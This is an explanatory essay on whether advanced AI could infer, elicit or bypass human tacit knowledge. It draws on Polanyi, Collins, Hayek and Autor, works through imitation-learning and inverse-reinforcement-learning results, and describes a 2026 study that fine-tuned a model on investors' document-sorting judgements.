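# Superintelligence and tacit knowledge: whether AI could infer it, elicit it or do without it

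## What tacit knowledge is and why it matters to forecasts of AI

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not written down, or cannot fully put into words. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone has stated in words, numbers, diagrams or code. Nearly every job uses both, and forecasts of what advanced AI will do at work depend partly on how a machine could acquire the tacit part.

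Suppose a clerk who handles household claims for an insurance company has a manual that lists the documents each claim needs, the sums she may approve alone and the deadlines for a reply. She also knows things that aren't in the manual, such as that one local plumber's invoices run high and that a certain broker never sends photographs unless somebody rings him. She could explain these things in a minute, but no one has asked, and she may have stopped noticing that she knows them. Sometimes the paperwork is complete and the sum is ordinary, but something in the claimant's account strikes her as wrong, so she picks up the phone. She is right often enough that colleagues bring her their doubtful cases, but when they ask what she noticed, she can only guess.

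### Polanyi's account

The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, and his book *Personal Knowledge* (1958). *Tacit Knowledge*, a London School of Economics guide, quotes his description of skill as the observance of "rules which are not known as such to the person following them". Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (1966, reissued 2009) contains the better-known version, "we can know more than we can tell".

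One of Polanyi's standard examples is riding a bicycle. A cyclist knows how to stay upright, so in some sense she knows how to make the many small muscular movements this requires. But she cannot list them, and her beliefs about them may be quite wrong. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) gives the physics. A rider who tips by an angle *a* while travelling at speed *v* should steer towards the side she is tipping to, along a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/*a*. This rule is fully explicit, but nobody learns to ride by memorising it.

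Polanyi explained tacit knowledge by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A person has focal awareness of a whole, such as a face or a piece of music, and subsidiary awareness of the particulars she relies on without attending to them, such as the shape of an eyebrow or the position of a finger. The two compete, so a pianist who concentrates on his fingers can bring his playing to a halt. This makes it harder to elicit a skill by having experts observe themselves, because the observation can disrupt the skill.

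He also drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but they could not identify the syllables when asked. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the finding for several years but confirmed it in 1960.

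Tacit knowledge need not stay hidden for ever. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, accepted that motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill. He held only that people could perform these movements before anyone had identified them, and that a learner who has mastered them separately must still discover the knack of combining them. How much more he meant to claim is unclear. LSE distinguishes a weak reading of his word "unspecifiable", that a skill works without anyone stating its rules, from a strong one, that nobody could ever state them. It suggests that Polanyi wanted to keep both.

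Which reading is right matters a good deal for AI. If the weak one is right, the clerk's hunches contain a regularity that a good enough observer might find. On LSE's analysis, the strong reading would mean that AI could not even begin to simulate skilled behaviour, because a program has to consist of statements. Machines now recognise faces, which was one of Polanyi's own examples. That counts against the strong reading, at least if one treats the millions of numbers inside a trained system as a statement of the skill.

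Polanyi also claimed that "all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge". Someone who learns a driving manual by heart still has to sit at the wheel and work out what its sentences refer to. Similarly, the claims manual may include an instruction to check that a description of damage is "adequate", but the clerk needs her experience to know when one is.

### Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins argued in 2010 that the term "tacit knowledge" covers three kinds of knowledge. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that sets out to model Polanyi's theory in a computer memory, summarises the three kinds and Collins's view of whether each can become explicit.

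Relational tacit knowledge is what people could say but have not said, because they keep it secret, have not noticed it or take it for granted. The plumber's high invoices are an example, and the fact becomes explicit once the clerk mentions it in a meeting. The problem for a machine is access, since it has to find out who knows and then either get them to tell it or find the fact reflected in the invoices.

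Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle or judging by touch whether plaster has dried. Collins thought science could make it explicit, in the sense that engineers could build a machine that reproduces the performance. Polanyi's formula shows how this might work. A rider cannot measure her angle and solve for *r* while wobbling, but a control system with good sensors can do both many times a second. So the difficulty is mostly measurement and hardware. Someone has to record forces and movements that no written document contains, and the machine needs a body that can act on them.

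Collective tacit knowledge is the sense of what is appropriate that people acquire by living in a community. The clerk knows how soon after a funeral she can decently send a widower a reminder about his missing form, and how to word it. Nobody taught her a rule, and the answer would differ in another country or another decade. Collins did not expect this kind of knowledge to become explicit in the foreseeable future, and he has argued that machines lack the socialisation that gives it to people. Whether or not he is right about machines, this kind is harder to capture than a plumber's prices, because no single person holds the standard and it changes while anyone is recording it.

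Real expertise mixes the three. The clerk's suspicion of a tidy-looking file may rest partly on a cue she could easily name once somebody pointed it out, and partly on a feel for how honest people in her town describe a burst pipe.

### Dispersed knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek raised a separate difficulty, about economic planning, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), two decades before Polanyi's 1966 book. He argued that a planner can consult scientific experts on general rules, but that an economy also runs on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", and almost everyone has some of this knowledge that nobody else has. In a passage reproduced in Econlib's *Notes on Hayek's The Use of Knowledge in Society*, he reasons that a planner who works from statistics cannot take direct account of such circumstances, and must leave the decisions that depend on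 them to the "man on the spot". That man, however, knows little of the wider economy.

Dispersed knowledge is easily confused with unsayable knowledge, but a machine would have to gather the two in different ways. The fact that the broker never sends photographs is dispersed, but someone who knows it could state it in one sentence. How to balance on a bicycle is unsayable, but hundreds of millions of people know it, and a researcher could begin studying it with any handful of them. To gather dispersed knowledge, a machine must reach a great many people or their records, and go back regularly because brokers and plumbers change. It may need only a few people to gather unsayable knowledge, but it must use something other than their testimony. The hardest knowledge to gather is both dispersed and unsayable, such as a single mechanic's ability to tell by ear that one ageing machine is about to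 fail.

### Polanyi's paradox

Economists used Polanyi's idea to explain why computers had changed some jobs but not others. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the observation that people's tacit knowledge of how the world works often exceeds their explicit understanding. In his view, it "foretells much of the history of computerization over the past five decades". A conventional program carries out steps that a programmer has written, so nobody can write one for a task whose steps nobody can state. Computers took over payroll arithmetic early but made slow progress with tasks such as tidying a room.

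In a commentary on the paper, Wladawsky-Berger (2014) describes the two ways around the paradox that Autor discusses. The first is environmental control, which means engineering the surroundings to make up for what the machine cannot do. A discussion of Autor's argument published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives the example of the Kiva robots that Amazon acquired in 2012 for its warehouses. The robots have limited dexterity, so they carry whole shelves across an orderly floor to a human worker, who picks out the item. They never need the human skill of finding and grasping a bottle of shampoo among other objects.

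The other way is machine learning. Engineers give the machine many examples of people doing the task and let it work out the pattern. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* describes this as "inferring the rules that we tacitly apply but do not explicitly understand". Autor was cautious about both, and called the remaining obstacles to replacing workers in tasks that need flexibility, judgement and common sense "immense". He wrote that in 2014, before large language models, so his description of the obstacle has held up better than his estimate of its size. He also stressed that machines generally complement the tasks they cannot take over. If software clears the routine files, the clerk's ability to spot the doubtful ones becomes worth more to her employer.

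### Three routes for a superintelligence

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, so forecasts of how it would handle tacit knowledge have to be based on evidence from people and existing AI systems.

Many of those systems are language models. A developer trains one by feeding it a huge amount of text and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting how each passage continues. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of one task, such as ten thousand old claims files with the clerk's decisions.

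A more capable system could come by the clerk's knowledge, or by her results, in three ways.

**Inference** means working out what people know from records of what they do or produce, without asking them. Polanyi thought that human apprentices learn in much this way. He wrote in 1958 that they watch and imitate a master, and so pick up even rules that the master does not know he follows. The input for inference is work traces, such as emails, edit histories, call recordings and keystroke logs. *El desafío de aprender de la experiencia humana*, a July 2026 article in the newspaper La Nación, says that a model can learn, for example, from a brand's past advertising copy, which reflects judgement that the organisation has built up over years.

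However, the record has to contain the relevant information. A finished brick wall embodies a bricklayer's skill, but according to the article, looking at thousands of walls will not reveal the best way to lay one, so someone has to film the bricklayer. Similarly, if the clerk's suspicion came from a claimant's tone on an unrecorded call, the file does not contain what she heard, and even a very intelligent reader will not find it there.

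**Elicitation** means drawing knowledge out of people by questions, interviews or requests to judge examples. It requires people who are willing, have the time and can answer what the machine asks. People often can't answer direct questions about what they do. Monumental AI, a Dutch company that builds bricklaying robots, interviewed bricklayers early in its work, and according to La Nación, a typical answer was that they had always done it that way. The company then learned from hours of video that bricklayers vibrate the hand slightly as they press a brick into the mortar, which helps the mortar enter the brick's pores and strengthens the bond. The robots now copy the movement.

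Asking people for judgements can elicit more of their tacit knowledge than asking for explanations. A person who cannot describe a face can still recognise it, and an expert who cannot define good design can still grade a design. Developers use this when they have experts grade a model's output on tasks with no simple test of success, then train the model to produce output that would get higher grades.

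**Bypass** means reaching the result by a method that does not need the human knowledge. One form is environmental control. The insurer could pay every claim below a certain sum without review, and the clerk's hunch would no longer matter for those claims. Another form is search. Polanyi had argued that a scientist needs tacit foreknowledge even to recognise a good problem. Chuma and colleagues recount that the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon replied in 1976 that nothing tacit is necessary, provided there is a generator of candidate solutions and a test for a correct one.

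This kind of bypass therefore needs a result that somebody can test easily and reliably without an expert's opinion, plus the means to make many attempts. Software often meets the condition, since a program either runs or fails. Judging whether an insurance claim is honest usually does not, because the insurer may never learn the answer. Chuma and colleagues accept Simon's main point but add that in the strongest modern systems, the sense of where to search is stored in learned numbers that no one can put into words. On that view, these systems do without human tacit knowledge because they have acquired some of their own.

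### Why forecasters care

A developer can copy a trained model to a thousand insurers in an afternoon. But if the model also needs to know each insurer's brokers and plumbers, and which written rules its staff ignore, someone has to gather that knowledge firm by firm from people who are busy and may not want to share it. Adoption could then lag years behind capability, and a forecaster who looked only at test scores would expect change too soon. The lag shrinks if a very capable system can infer most of what it needs from records that firms already keep, or redesign the work so that it no longer depends on local knowledge. Forecasters disagree about the speed of adoption partly because they make different guesses about how much of the work each route could cover.

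## What can be learned from watching, in principle

Inference requires less from people than the other two routes, since nobody has to answer questions or reorganise an office. But better AI helps only when a system isn't capable enough to find a pattern in a record, not when the record doesn't contain the pattern.

*What kinds of learning will be valuable* (Matuschak, 2025) distinguishes tasks a model fails for lack of ability from those it fails for lack of information. When GPT-4 made mistakes in translating code from JavaScript to Python, it had all the information it needed and a right answer existed, so a more capable model could do the job. But if a model cannot perceive a person's gut reaction to a proposal, no amount of reasoning will reveal it. Matuschak adds that people often find out what they want by doing a task. An architect's client who changes her mind on seeing the first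 drawings had no settled preference a week earlier, so even a complete record of that week would not contain one.

### An accuracy ceiling

Suppose the claims clerk settles doubtful cases by asking the claimant on the phone how the damage happened. She rejects the claim if he hesitates and accepts it if he doesn't. Half of these claimants hesitate. The insurer does not record calls, so the file contains only indirect evidence of hesitation. Four in five of the claimants who hesitate later correct their forms, compared with one in five of the others.

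A system that has only the form does best by predicting a rejection whenever the form contains a correction and an acceptance otherwise, which is right 80% of the time. A more intelligent system could not do better, because nothing on the form distinguishes the cases this rule gets wrong from those it gets right. This 80% is the accuracy ceiling, the highest accuracy that any predictor can reach from the information it has.

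Information theory expresses the same limit in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so the system needs one bit per case to know the clerk's cue. A record that agrees with the cue with probability *p* supplies 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. For *p* = 0.8, this is about 0.28 of the one bit needed.

The ceiling rises if the system finds more traces. Perhaps hesitant claimants also send their photographs late and the clerk keeps their files open for longer, and each of these traces also matches the cue 80% of the time. The system can then take a majority vote of the three traces, which is right whenever at least two of them are right. If their errors are independent given the cue, this happens with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

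| What the system has | Bits about the cue | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50% |
| One record | 0.28 | 80% |
| Three independent records | 0.59 | 89.6% |
| Five independent records | 0.76 | 94.2% |
| A sensor for the cue, or a truthful answer about it | 1 | 100% |

The gain depends heavily on the signs being independent. If claimants correct their forms and send photographs late for the same reason, such as lost paperwork, the two signs will often mislead together, and having both adds less. Three copies of the same record add no information, so the ceiling stays at 80%.

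A recording of the call would raise the system's accuracy to 100%. So would asking the clerk whether the claimant hesitated, if she remembers and tells the truth. The system can get close to that without asking her about every case. The three records all agree in 52% of cases, and there the prediction is right about 98.5% of the time. If the system asks her only about the other 48%, its overall accuracy rises from 89.6% to 99.2%. Inference and elicitation therefore work well together, because a system that has learned from the files can identify the cases where the clerk's answer would help most.

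A more capable system can use more of the traces. A weak system might read only the form, while a stronger one might also notice how long the file stayed open or that the clerk's notes were unusually short. Neither can do better than all the traces together allow, and in practice nobody knows where that limit is. An analyst stuck at 80% accuracy cannot tell from that figure alone whether the rest of the cue is missing from the files or just hard to find.

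The ceiling also applies only to predicting the clerk's decisions. If hesitation is a poor sign of fraud, a system trained on how claims turned out might judge them better than she does without learning her cue.

### When the expert sees more than the learner

In the clerk's case, a poor record was still better than none. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, constructed a case in which an imitator gains nothing from its record however long it watches. They were studying imitation learning, which trains a system to act as a demonstrator did in the same observed situation. Their example is drone footage of motorway traffic. It shows each car's position and speed but not the tail light of the car in front, which a human driver also watches.

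They simplify this to three variables that are each 0 or 1: the traffic situation on the film (*Z*), the tail light (*L*) and the driver's action (*X*). *Z* and *L* are independent, and each is 1 half the time. The driver chooses *X* = 1 when *Z* and *L* match and *X* = 0 when they differ. This is always the right choice, so her average score is 1. The film doesn't show *L*, so she seems to choose *X* = 1 half the time whatever the value of *Z*. An imitator that reproduces these frequencies perfectly chooses at random and scores 0.5 on average. Any other rule based on *Z* alone would score the same, because the light is as likely to be on as off whatever the value of *Z*. More film wouldn't help, because it would only confirm the same frequencies.

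Zhang and colleagues also proved when copying is safe, given a diagram of what causes what that includes the things the imitator cannot see. The imitator can be sure of matching the expert's results if and only if it sees some set of variables that accounts for every connection between the expert's action and the outcome, apart from the effect of the action itself. The hidden tail light violates this condition because it influences both what the driver does and whether doing it is right. A hidden influence on the action alone does no harm. If the clerk is stricter on some days because she slept badly, and her sleep has nothing to do with which claims arrive, a system can copy her average strictness and get the same results on average.

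The condition is strict because the guarantee has to hold for any numbers that fit the diagram. An imitator that has the actual numbers can sometimes succeed where the general guarantee fails. In one of the paper's examples, the expert succeeds 82% of the time for reasons that are partly hidden. The imitator can match her by always taking the same action, and it can work this out from records of the result and of a step between the action and the result. If nobody records the result, a recorded substitute can sometimes be used instead.

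Later work looks for traces of the hidden cue in earlier events. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, distinguish variables that the expert sees and the imitator doesn't from noise that neither sees. Their method uses the history of each demonstration to deal with both, and did better than earlier causal methods in simulated control tasks. They prove a limit on how far the imitator can fall short of the expert, but not that it will match her.

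All these methods depend on the hidden cue leaving a usable trace, or on someone knowing enough about the causes to draw the diagram. In the motorway example, when only *Z* is recorded, the cue leaves no such trace, so someone has to film the tail light or ask the driver what she was looking at.

### Copying the wrong cause

More sensors can also make an imitator worse. In another motorway test, Zhang and colleagues gave an ordinary imitator one extra variable, the braking of a car in the next lane. The distance between its results and the expert's was 0.29, where 0 is a perfect match. An imitator that used the causal diagram, and therefore ignored the other car, came within 0.002.

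de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, had described a similar trap. Imagine training a network to drive from film of a human driver that shows both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever she brakes. The network can predict her braking very well from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. Once it is driving by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, and it fails to brake for a pedestrian. If the trainers cover the dashboard, the same network has to rely on the road and drives well.

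Office files contain many signals like the dashboard light. When the clerk becomes suspicious, she sends the claimant a letter asking for receipts, and a copy goes into the file. A system trained on complete old files could learn that a letter means suspicion. It would predict her decisions almost perfectly on other old files but fail on a new claim, because she has not yet sent a letter.

De Haan and colleagues measured the problem with a simulated car that has to climb a hill, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. For each task they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but gave one of them the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input. All the networks predicted new demonstrations with almost no error. When the networks controlled the car, robot or game themselves, the ones with the extra input needed far more demonstrations to do as well as the others,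 or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the demonstrator more accurately but played worse.

The paper reproduces a similar result from other researchers, who trained networks to drive in a realistic video game. The network that saw the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator better than the one that didn't, but it covered only about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, though collision counts varied a lot. An employer who tests a system only by how well it predicts past decisions could therefore choose the wrong one.

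De Haan and colleagues propose experiments as a remedy. Each of *n* variables may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ possible explanations. They train one network that can act on any of these explanations, then test which is right. They can ask the expert what she would do in the situations where the explanations predict the most different actions, or they can have the network act on different explanations and see which gets the highest score. On the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, a few dozen trial runs were enough to find the true causes. Asking the expert also helped on these two tasks, but not on the Atari games.

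This remedy works only if the true cause is among the network's inputs, so it does not help when the tail light is hidden. The network must also be able to separate the variables from one another, and the researchers tested the method only in simplified settings. In an office, trial runs would give some claimants the wrong answer.

Another solution is to record what the expert attends to. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands beside a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which fails if someone moves the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) addresses this kind of confusion by training the network with recordings of the demonstrator's gaze, so that it relies more on what she looked at. Gaze recordings are particularly promising for tacit knowledge, since an expert may look at a detail that she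 would not think to mention.

Collecting more data of the same kind is less promising. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a study in which researchers trained systems to infer the goals of three robot tasks from judgments about which of two attempts was better. The systems still relied on the wrong features after many such comparisons. If the cup and the bowl are side by side in every attempt, more comparisons will not show which one matters, but an attempt with the bowl elsewhere might.

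### Many goals fit the same behaviour

A system can handle the same sort of cases as the clerk without knowing what she is trying to achieve, but it needs to know her aims if a new kind of claim comes in or if the insurer wants it to serve those aims better than she does. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer them from behaviour. It represents them as a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a numerical score for desirability.

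In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the reward functions that would fit the behaviour of an expert who acts in the best possible way for her goals. There are always many. The most trivial, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, gives zero to everything, which makes every way of behaving equally good. Doubling all the rewards in a function that fits also produces another that fits. If the expert is perfectly rational, this ambiguity is manageable, because an observer could watch her in enough different environments to rule out the alternatives that matter.

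Real experts make mistakes, so their behaviour doesn't always show what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and limitations. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*), and has to work out both parts. When the clerk pays a widower who never sent his form, she may care more about kindness than procedure, or she may care about procedure and have made a mistake. Her behaviour would even fit a wish to treat widowers badly, if she consistently failed to act on it.

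Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function at all fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof is easy, because one can always define a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the rewards are. Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation, and the paper's main result is that simplicity does not help here. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Some of the shortest explanations are absurd:

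- The person wants nothing and simply behaves as she does.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing, and does it.
- At every moment she wants to avoid what she is doing, and always picks the worst option.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. Reversing both the goals and the planner in any sensible explanation also produces another that is about as short, in which the person wants the opposite but tends to act against that goal. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a formal proof, that the explanation most people would accept is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify, for instance, how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision.

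The theorem assumes an observer who already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, so it sets no limit on predicting or copying that person. A system could do the clerk's job as she does it without working out what she wants. But watching her for longer will not reveal what she wants, because the theorem's observer already knows everything she would do.

Prior knowledge of how people's goals relate to their behaviour does settle it. Armstrong and Mindermann call this knowledge "normative assumptions", for instance about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. They note that people constantly judge one another's aims and lapses, and often agree, so people must share assumptions of this kind. A language model has been trained on an enormous number of such judgements in novels, reviews and court reports, so it probably begins with a fair approximation to the shared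 assumptions. It still has to treat most of what people write about themselves as roughly sincere, which is itself an assumption about how behaviour relates to belief. This may be good enough for ordinary work, but the risk of error is greater where the clerk's colleagues would disagree about whether she had been kind or careless.

### A falling apple

These results concern a learner that can watch for as long as it likes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, raised the opposite question of how much a superintelligence could learn from very little. In his *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story that makes an argument, humanity has an average IQ of 140 and receives a message from stars that flicker once a second. The message lasts a month and a half and contains 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte. Scientists study it for ten years and arrive at two leading theories of the world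 it depicts. Then a second message begins, and within 128 bits they can tell which theory was on the right track.

Yudkowsky concludes that people use only a tiny part of the information in what they see. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might not yet rank the theory above Newton's. The story illustrates his claim but isn't evidence for it, because Yudkowsky decided what the scientists would discover.

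Yudkowsky acknowledged in *That Alien Message* that information has limits: on average, one more bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, a repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity reveals nothing about it. The clerk's 0.28 bits follow from the same mathematics. Yudkowsky argued that these limits lie far above anything people achieve, so it is a mistake to assume that a superintelligence would be stuck near the human level.

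In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), the computational physicist who blogs as titotal argued that a video of the apple would not be enough. A superintelligence would learn a great deal from the first few frames, perhaps including that the world has three dimensions and that objects accelerate as they fall. But the twenty-first frame would show little that the first twenty had not. A better camera would not help much either, just as a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with the lens cap on collects no more useful information than a toy one.

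The physics also makes this unlikely. In Newton's theory, all masses attract one another, but the force between two apples half a metre apart is only a few trillionths of a newton. titotal calculates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. On film the apples fall side by side, with no visible sign of attraction between them. A superintelligence could explain the fall by supposing that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires a gigantic mass somewhere out of view. To detect the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from centuries of observing Mercury and from photographs of a solar eclipse.

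Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than it first appears. Yudkowsky said that the superintelligence would be considering relativity, while titotal attacks the stronger claim that it would find relativity reasonably likely, and acknowledges that the passage can be read in other ways. A system that runs through every simple set of equations will eventually consider Einstein's. But titotal is more persuasive on the stronger claim, because several theories fit the frames and choosing between them requires observations that the webcam can't make. Still, titotal concedes that any real AI would have far more data.

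*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper by a researcher at Google DeepMind, treats general relativity as a discovery that Einstein made when observations were scarce, and argues that language models lack the ability to make such a leap to a new explanation. Whether or not that is true of language models, Einstein's example suggests that an excellent reasoner can discover a great deal from few new observations. He already knew the physics of the previous two centuries, but a superintelligence that had read the world's libraries would know it too.

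Background knowledge helps most where the thing to learn is simple or general. The laws of gravity fit on a few lines, and a system that prefers simple theories has some chance of guessing them. It couldn't guess which plumber overcharges, as the clerk knows, because the answer is no simpler for one plumber than for another and can't be derived from a theory of plumbing or human nature. A superintelligence would know that some tradesmen inflate their bills and how to spot it, but it would still need evidence about the particular plumber, perhaps a handful of invoices. The knowledge of time and place that Hayek described is mostly of this sort.

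Both writers' arguments apply to an office. Yudkowsky's suggests that a firm's records reveal much more than its managers suppose, because even a faint correlation carries some information and a large firm has millions of documents. But other factors often hide a faint correlation, as a breeze hides the gravitational pull between two apples. A file may have stayed open for a long time because the claimant hesitated or because the clerk went to lunch. With enough files, such unrelated delays average out, but there may never be enough to detect a cue that only one person uses, on a few dozen cases a year.

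### Knowledge that comes from taking part

Some philosophers and sociologists think that a system that only watches would lack something even with perfect records. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who drew on Polanyi and Martin Heidegger, was one of them. A reader commenting on a Cosmos Institute essay summarises his argument as saying that intelligence comes from "practical involvement in a world that resists us". The same reader suggests that mathematics and programming may already give AI something like such a world, since it can run a program, see it fail and try again. That answer works for any task where a machine can practise and find out how it did, even if there is no one to demonstrate the task. It also fits de Haan and colleagues' finding that a few trial runs resolved what watching alone could not.

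Harry Collins's objection concerns collective tacit knowledge. He argues that learning from the internet differs from being brought up among people. In *Large language models and scientific discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) compare how language models gather data with how scientists build knowledge, drawing on a 2014 study in which scientists explained how they chose to ignore a fringe paper on gravitational waves. The case is a good test because a fringe paper can have equations, references and a respectable layout like any other. If physicists decide whom to take seriously mainly by talking to one another, and few of them publish rebuttals, then a model limited to the literature may not detect that the field has dismissed the paper.

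Taken that way, the objection is a case of the accuracy ceiling. The physicists' conversations are the hidden cue, and a system that could listen to them or question a few physicists would do better. Many workplaces already record meetings and keep chat messages. A system that works alongside people also learns some of what a newcomer learns, because colleagues correct it when, for example, it misjudges the tone of a letter. Access would remain a real obstacle in practice, though not in principle, because people say the most revealing things when they think no one is recording.

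Collins can answer that taking part does more than supply information, because members of a community also settle its standards by how they react to new cases. When the first clerk sent a condolence message by text, there was not yet a standard for whether this was acceptable, and her colleagues and customers set one by their reactions. A machine with perfect records could not have known the standard beforehand, but neither could a human newcomer, and the clerk herself was guessing. For most practical purposes, an employer needs a system that guesses about as well as an experienced member of staff and keeps up as the standard changes. The employer can have that without deciding whether the system belongs to the community.

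A different reply concerns what is inside a language model. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Roughly, Davies holds that someone has tacit knowledge of a rule if the same internal state causes her behaviour in all the cases the rule covers, whether or not she can state the rule. A person who had memorised each case separately would behave in the same way without having the knowledge. Davies denied that neural networks could meet his conditions, but Budding argues that some features of how language models are built do meet them.

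If she is right, we cannot dismiss a language model's unstated knowledge as mere imitation of the surface of text. Her argument does not refute Collins, though, because the two mean different things by tacit knowledge. Davies's conditions concern how a system's knowledge is organised, while Collins asks where a particular kind of knowledge can come from. A model that learned from another country's letters might have a well-organised internal rule for when to write to the bereaved, but it could still be the wrong rule.

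Chuma and colleagues offer some support to each side. In their computer memory, some tacit structure becomes explicit as soon as someone enters a new query. Another kind, which ranks some paths through the stored records above others, disappears when the system is set to make every step exactly traceable, rather like the skill of Polanyi's pianist. If human skill contains anything similar, watching has an advantage over asking, because it doesn't disturb the performer. But the computer memory contains nothing that corresponds to collective tacit knowledge, and the researchers leave it to a human community to judge the value of the results.

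We may never settle by argument whether a machine can have a community's standards in Collins's full sense, but we can more easily test how well it predicts them. An insurer could show a system its past correspondence, ask it when to send the widower his reminder, and compare the answer with the dates several experienced clerks would choose.

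## Experiments on learning expert judgement from examples

In 2026, researchers published three tests that gave language models records of people's decisions and compared the results with what someone had managed to put into words. The decisions came from investors, maths tutors, and the editors, reviewers and readers who determine which texts succeed.

### Investors sorting documents

The first test came from the hedge fund Bridgewater and Thinking Machines, an AI start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published in June 2026, describes how a Bridgewater team trained a model to sort the documents that its investors receive. There were six tasks:

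- Decide whether a news article matters to a senior investment professional.
- Decide whether a central bank document signals which way interest rates will move.
- Decide whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question.
- Decide whether a research document contains only recurring text or also analysis of a specific issue, and find the last page of that analysis.
- Find where the boilerplate begins in a document.
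- Find where the boilerplate begins in an email.

Investors find these tasks trivial but struggle to explain how they decide. For example, they consider an article about Donald Trump's threat of new tariffs on China relevant and one about his claim to Greenland irrelevant, although both touch on geopolitics and finance.

The team scored each model by how often it agreed with the investors. Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% when the prompt only stated the task. The experts then wrote instructions and suggested changing some of the questions. A small company's stock market listing is financial news, for instance, but it is too minor to interest a Bridgewater investor who follows whole economies. So the team asked the models to sort articles into three groups: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. These changes raised accuracy to the mid-70s,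 and the best model reached 78.2%. Software that improves prompts automatically did not raise accuracy any further. The investors wanted at least 80% before they would trust a system in their daily work.

Fine-tuning got a model past that threshold. The team started with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and train further. Training raised its score from 44.8% to 84.7%. The trained model made about 30% fewer mistakes than the best of the leading commercial models, and each task cost nearly 14 times less to run.

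The team first bought labels for this training from outside contractors who were not investment experts, and models trained on these labels did poorly. When the researchers read a model's written reasoning, they realised that many of the labels were wrong. Like the models with simple prompts, the contractors probably knew what the task was but not what a Bridgewater investor would find interesting.

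Having investors relabel everything would have been expensive, so the team trained a model on the contractors' labels and had it label the same documents. If a model cannot reproduce a label from its own training data, either the case is difficult or the label does not fit the pattern of the others, often because it is wrong. Investors reviewed only the documents where the model and the contractors disagreed, so the study combined inference with elicitation. This method saves much expert time, but it can miss mistakes that contractors make consistently. If they had marked every small listing as interesting, the model would have learned to do the same, and investors would not have reviewed those labels.

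### How much could the investors say?

Out of 100 documents, a model that knows only the task gets about 50 right. The experts' written instructions add 25 to 28, and training on examples adds another 7 to 10, which leaves about 15 wrong. If these scores do measure tacit knowledge, the investors could put into words roughly three-quarters of what a model needed to learn from them, and it had to learn the rest from examples.

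This split is only suggestive, partly because the scores belong to different models. The report doesn't give a leading commercial model's score after training on the same labels, or the prompt that produced Qwen's 44.8%, so part of the final step may reflect differences between the models.

The value of the examples also depended heavily on the training method. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. With a standard method, Qwen reached only 73.5%, less than the best commercial model with good instructions. The team then made three changes:

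- It trained on the six tasks in rotation, one batch at a time.
- It changed the rule that limits how strongly any one answer can alter the model.
- It penalised the model for drifting away from a "teacher", which was the best version of itself so far.

Leaving out any one of these changes brought the score back down to between 72% and 75%. If the researchers had stopped at the standard method, they might have concluded that nothing could be learned from examples beyond what the experts could put into words. A better method than theirs might extract still more from the examples.

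The written instructions also leave out some things that the investors could have said. Their point about small listings was easy to state once somebody had a reason to ask. In Collins's terms, it was relational tacit knowledge, and some of what the model learned from examples may be of the same kind. A skilled interviewer might have helped the investors put more of what they already knew into words.

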